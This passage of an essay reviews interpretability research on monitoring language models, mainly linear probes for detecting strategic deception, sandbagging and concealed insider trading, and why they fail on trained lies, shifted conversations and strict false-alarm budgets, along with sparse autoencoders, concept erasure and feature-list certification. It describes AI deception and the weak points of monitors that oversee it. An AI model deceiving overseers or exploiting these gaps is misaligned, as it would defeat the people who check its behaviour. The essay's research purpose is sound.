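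In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such a probe to detect strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model states simple facts, once when instructed to pretend to be an honest person and once when instructed to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true. For example, they include "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that follows.

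The test sets included concealed insider trading, deliberate underperformance on evaluations (sandbagging) and role-played deception. On datasets such as the first two, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was above 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one more than 96 per cent of the time. The study also reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with 1 per cent false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from the scores of single tokens even though the probe classifies a response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on the role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

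### Other lies, other models

The original pair of instructions worked much worse when Natarajan and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 9B. Across ten deception datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. On sandbagging it was 0.518, hardly better than guessing.

These failures don't refute the measurement version. Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate linear probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So nearly every dataset had an excellent linear readout, although some of these probes may have relied on something other than deception. The mistake was expecting one readout to work on every dataset. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5 per cent. Using the best instructions for each dataset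 raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers identified these after seeing the results. The best single instruction pair, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many probes confuse truth with obedience. One of their tests asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer "(13)" breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer "[11]" follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on this test, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly. It was still linear, and it scored 1.000.

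That is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove this confusion. In a more convincing test, they compared true and false answers under the same system prompt, such as one that tells the model to be a flat-earther. The new probe reached 0.976 on this test, and the best earlier probe reached 0.901. A failed linear probe may therefore need better training data rather than a non-linear form.

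Lies that a model learned in training are harder to detect than prompted ones. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the belief they denied. They then retrained the 2025 probe for each model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on trained ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The scores therefore still carried some information about lying, but the threshold, which was set on ordinary chat responses, was in the wrong place. The researchers also tried small non-linear networks as probes, so linearity is unlikely to be the whole problem.

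A probe's readout can reverse during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes a factuality probe that kept working on basic science questions while Gemma 3 processed a conversation about chakras. On questions about the conversation's own topic, the probe began to rate false answers as more factual than true ones, even though its training data included an "opposite day" on which the model gives wrong answers on purpose. A developer who rechecked the probe only on general knowledge would have missed the failure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes that detect cyber misuse, reports that shifts in the data remain difficult for both probes and language models used as classifiers.

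A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8 per cent of cases at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, but only 18.9 per cent at a 1 per cent rate. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, even the stricter setting would produce about 100 false alarms for each deceptive response, and the probe would miss most of the deceptive responses.

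### Linear against non-linear monitors

Non-linear probes seem to do better than linear ones on some tasks but not others. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested both kinds on three models, using pairs of factual and hallucinated answers. A well-regularised linear probe had a mean AUROC of 0.952, and a small non-linear network's AUROC never differed from the linear probe's by more than 0.002.

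Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found a clear advantage for non-linear probes. They trained all their probes on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others as well. The table gives the AUROC of the best linear probe, then that of the non-linear one:

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
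| Gemma-2-2b | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.57 |

The labels may explain much of the gap. The researchers added "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers, and the probe had to predict whether the added word was right. They made all four combinations of answer correctness and added word equally common, so that a probe could not rely on the length or style of the answer. But this also makes the label the product of two features, like the colour of an Othello disc. If the activation stored only the correctness of the answer and the added word, each along its own direction, a linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5. The linear probes did better than that, which suggests that the models had already partly computed the product. A non-linear probe can compute more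 of it itself.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal for correctness. Their experiment shows this for the verdict, but not for correctness. To test whether correctness is linear, they could train separate linear probes on the answers followed by "True" and those followed by "False". If it is, most of the gap should disappear.

Non-linear probes don't always transfer better than linear ones. In *Activations as Features* (2025), linear probes scored essays on unfamiliar topics better than non-linear probes did. But even a nearly perfect linear probe can fail to transfer. Lee, Seo and Lim found that the hallucination directions in their three datasets were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.12. In a small pilot, a direction derived from paired answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself.

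If no linear probe is good enough, developers can still use a non-linear monitor. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the probe does part of the computation, as long as it catches the right cases. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with higher powers:

w₀ + wᵀh + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣᵀh)² + …

The squared terms can multiply two features x and y, because xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. The first two terms of the monitor's formula are an ordinary linear probe, and the monitor computes the rest only when the probe's result is uncertain. On some models, the longer formula improved accuracy by up to 10 per cent for particular categories of harmful prompts.

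### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

Sparse autoencoders depend on the additive version because they rebuild each activation as a sum of fixed directions. If a feature's vector changes direction as the feature gets stronger, the autoencoder has to use several directions to describe it, as it does for curved representations. The method also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a text, which the reversed factuality readings call into question.

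A sparse autoencoder's sum of features never matches the activation exactly, and researchers call the remaining error dark matter. In 2024, Joshua Engels and two colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error vector and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

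The predictable half of the error is compatible with the additive version, because features the autoencoder has not yet learned would leave roughly this kind of error. The other half isn't necessarily evidence against that version. Suppose the activation is s·d, with a fixed direction d and a strength s between 0 and 10, and the autoencoder ignores strengths below 1. The error is then s·d below that threshold and zero above it, which is not a linear function of the activation even though the feature is additive. The error would be stronger evidence against the additive version if it appeared only when certain features occurred together and better training did not remove it.

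Autoencoders have also shown little benefit in practical comparisons. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with simpler methods on 113 datasets, and repeated the comparison with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. The autoencoder features sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to the simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. An autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so they can't add information and could help only by making a concept easier to learn. One would expect them to do so if they matched the model's own concepts, so the result is weak evidence that they don't. It doesn't affect the measurement version.

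Even if the additive version is false, an autoencoder may reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Smith, who worked on autoencoders at Google DeepMind, later described them as more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Concept erasure removes a concept from a model's activations, for example to stop a model from using an applicant's gender. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced a method called LEACE. For a concept with two values, it replaces each activation h by

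h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Here δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The method reads the concept with the vector Σ⁻¹δ and subtracts a multiple of δ from each activation, so the difference between the class averages becomes δ − δ = 0.

The guarantee follows from this equality because any linear score wᵀh′ + b now has the same average in both classes. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing all the scores in a class with their average never increases the loss. Therefore, no linear classifier trained on h′ can have a lower loss than the best classifier that gives every activation the same score. Of the many transformations with this property, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

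A non-linear classifier may still find the concept. Let z be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let s be 1 or −1 at random. Suppose the activation is (z, s, z·s). The class averages are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so LEACE sets the first number to zero and leaves the others alone:

| Gender | Activation after erasure | Product of the last two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| woman | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| woman | (0, −1, −1) | 1 |
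| man | (0, 1, −1) | −1 |
| man | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

Both class averages are now zero, but the product gives the gender without error. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so they could also compute this product. Even a hand-picked linear threshold could classify three of the four cases correctly, because the guarantee covers loss, not accuracy.

Erasure depends on a stronger claim than the measurement version. A linear function must be able to read out the concept, and there must also be no usable trace of it that only a non-linear function can read. Researchers can test this by training a non-linear probe on the erased activations and checking whether the model still acts on the concept. If the model does, a linear classifier trained on those activations still can't recover the concept, but the rest of the network can use it.

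The guarantee also changes how to interpret some experiments. When Lee, Seo and Lim removed the average difference between factual and hallucinated answers, linear detection fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They infer that this direction is necessary for detection. But removing this difference makes the class averages equal in any dataset, so the linear classifier had to fail whatever the geometry. A non-linear probe on the remaining activations would be a better test.

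*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) removed one direction after another and found about 20 that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in two larger models. These numbers don't show that deception has that many dimensions, because a feature with a single direction can produce several directions in the count. In the example with cats and happiness, the cat feature adds the vector (1, 0), but the probe that reads it is (1, −0.5). Removing the probe's direction from the activations leaves (0.2, 0.4) of the cat vector, so a second probe can still partly detect cats.

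### How many dimensions to swap

Distributed alignment search, which swaps k rotated coordinates of the activation between two prompts, needs the subspace version with a stated k.

If k is too small, the search can miss a variable that is there. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Copying only the first coordinate from Thursday to Monday gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. Copying along a line parallel to the one joining Monday and Thursday would move Monday exactly to Thursday, but the same line would fail for most other pairs. Copying both coordinates (k = 2) works for every pair.

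If k is too large, the test may become too easy. Suppose the activation also contains the number of days to add, and a researcher wants to copy only the starting day from "four days from Thursday" into "two days from Monday". The model should answer "Saturday". If the swap also copies the number, it will answer "Monday", which exposes the mistake. But if both prompts say "two days", copying the whole activation also gives "Saturday". The prompts should therefore differ in other variables as well as the starting day. The researcher should also fix k in advance or report the results for every k.

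The subspace version is doubtful if swaps fail at the stated k, the search is known to work on comparable cases, and copying the whole activation still changes the answer as predicted. Copying whole activations would remain useful, because it doesn't depend on the information being represented linearly.

### A list of every feature

The most ambitious proposal is to list all of a model's features and certify the model if none is dangerous. Smith argues that this requires the strong hypothesis, since a feature that is not a direction would never appear on the list. People must also be able to understand each direction by itself. A direction that counts the steps of an internal procedure, for example, might be linear, but nobody could work out its role from the texts that activate it.

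His main objection is that a system can do something without representing it anywhere. He takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls such knowledge tacit. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead. It must store the chosen move, but it may not store the reasons anywhere. Similarly, bacteria act as if they were trying to spread their genes, although nothing inside them represents that goal. A language model might pursue a harmful goal in the same way and pass an inspection of its features. So although a list of features can reveal a dangerous one, finding none wouldn't show that the model is safe.

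One reader of Smith's essay replied that current techniques can't distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret, and another asked whether any experiment could. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that did not fit the feature model would be strong counter-evidence. But the distinction hardly matters for certification. Developers can't check a feature they don't understand, so the plan fails in both cases.

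Another reader suggested that the transformer layers that process each token separately are already such structures, because they are non-linear. Smith called this the most straightforward interpretation. But a non-linear layer can take linear features as input and produce linear features as output, so the layers' non-linearity alone doesn't refute the strong hypothesis.

A third reader argued that wherever a network must choose between options, there should be a direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. Smith replied that this was an empirical question, though he allows in his chess example that the program stores its decision. If the argument is right, it helps a monitoring probe more than a certificate, because a probe might detect that a model has decided to give a false answer even if no feature represents the goal behind the decision.

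In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have said more confidently that the strong hypothesis is wrong. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, he asked, how does the feature understand it? He thinks this objection probably rules out any version in which each feature has its own human meaning. He finds a version without that requirement more defensible but is still sceptical of it.

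The table lists what each tool needs and what evidence would damage it:

| Tool | Version it needs | Damaging evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear monitoring probe | Measurement, for one concept on the data it will meet | The best linear probe misses too many cases at the allowed false-alarm rate, even with representative training data |
| Steering vector | Intervention | Every fixed vector fails on many prompts or disturbs unrelated concepts |
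| Sparse autoencoder | Additive | Feature vectors turn as features get stronger or occur together |
| Linear concept erasure | Measurement, and no usable non-linear trace | A non-linear probe recovers the concept after erasure, and the model still acts on it |
| Distributed alignment search | Subspace, with a stated dimension | Swaps of that dimension fail, but copying the whole activation works |
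| Certification by listing features | Strong hypothesis, with features that people can understand | The model has a dangerous ability or goal that no feature on the list represents |
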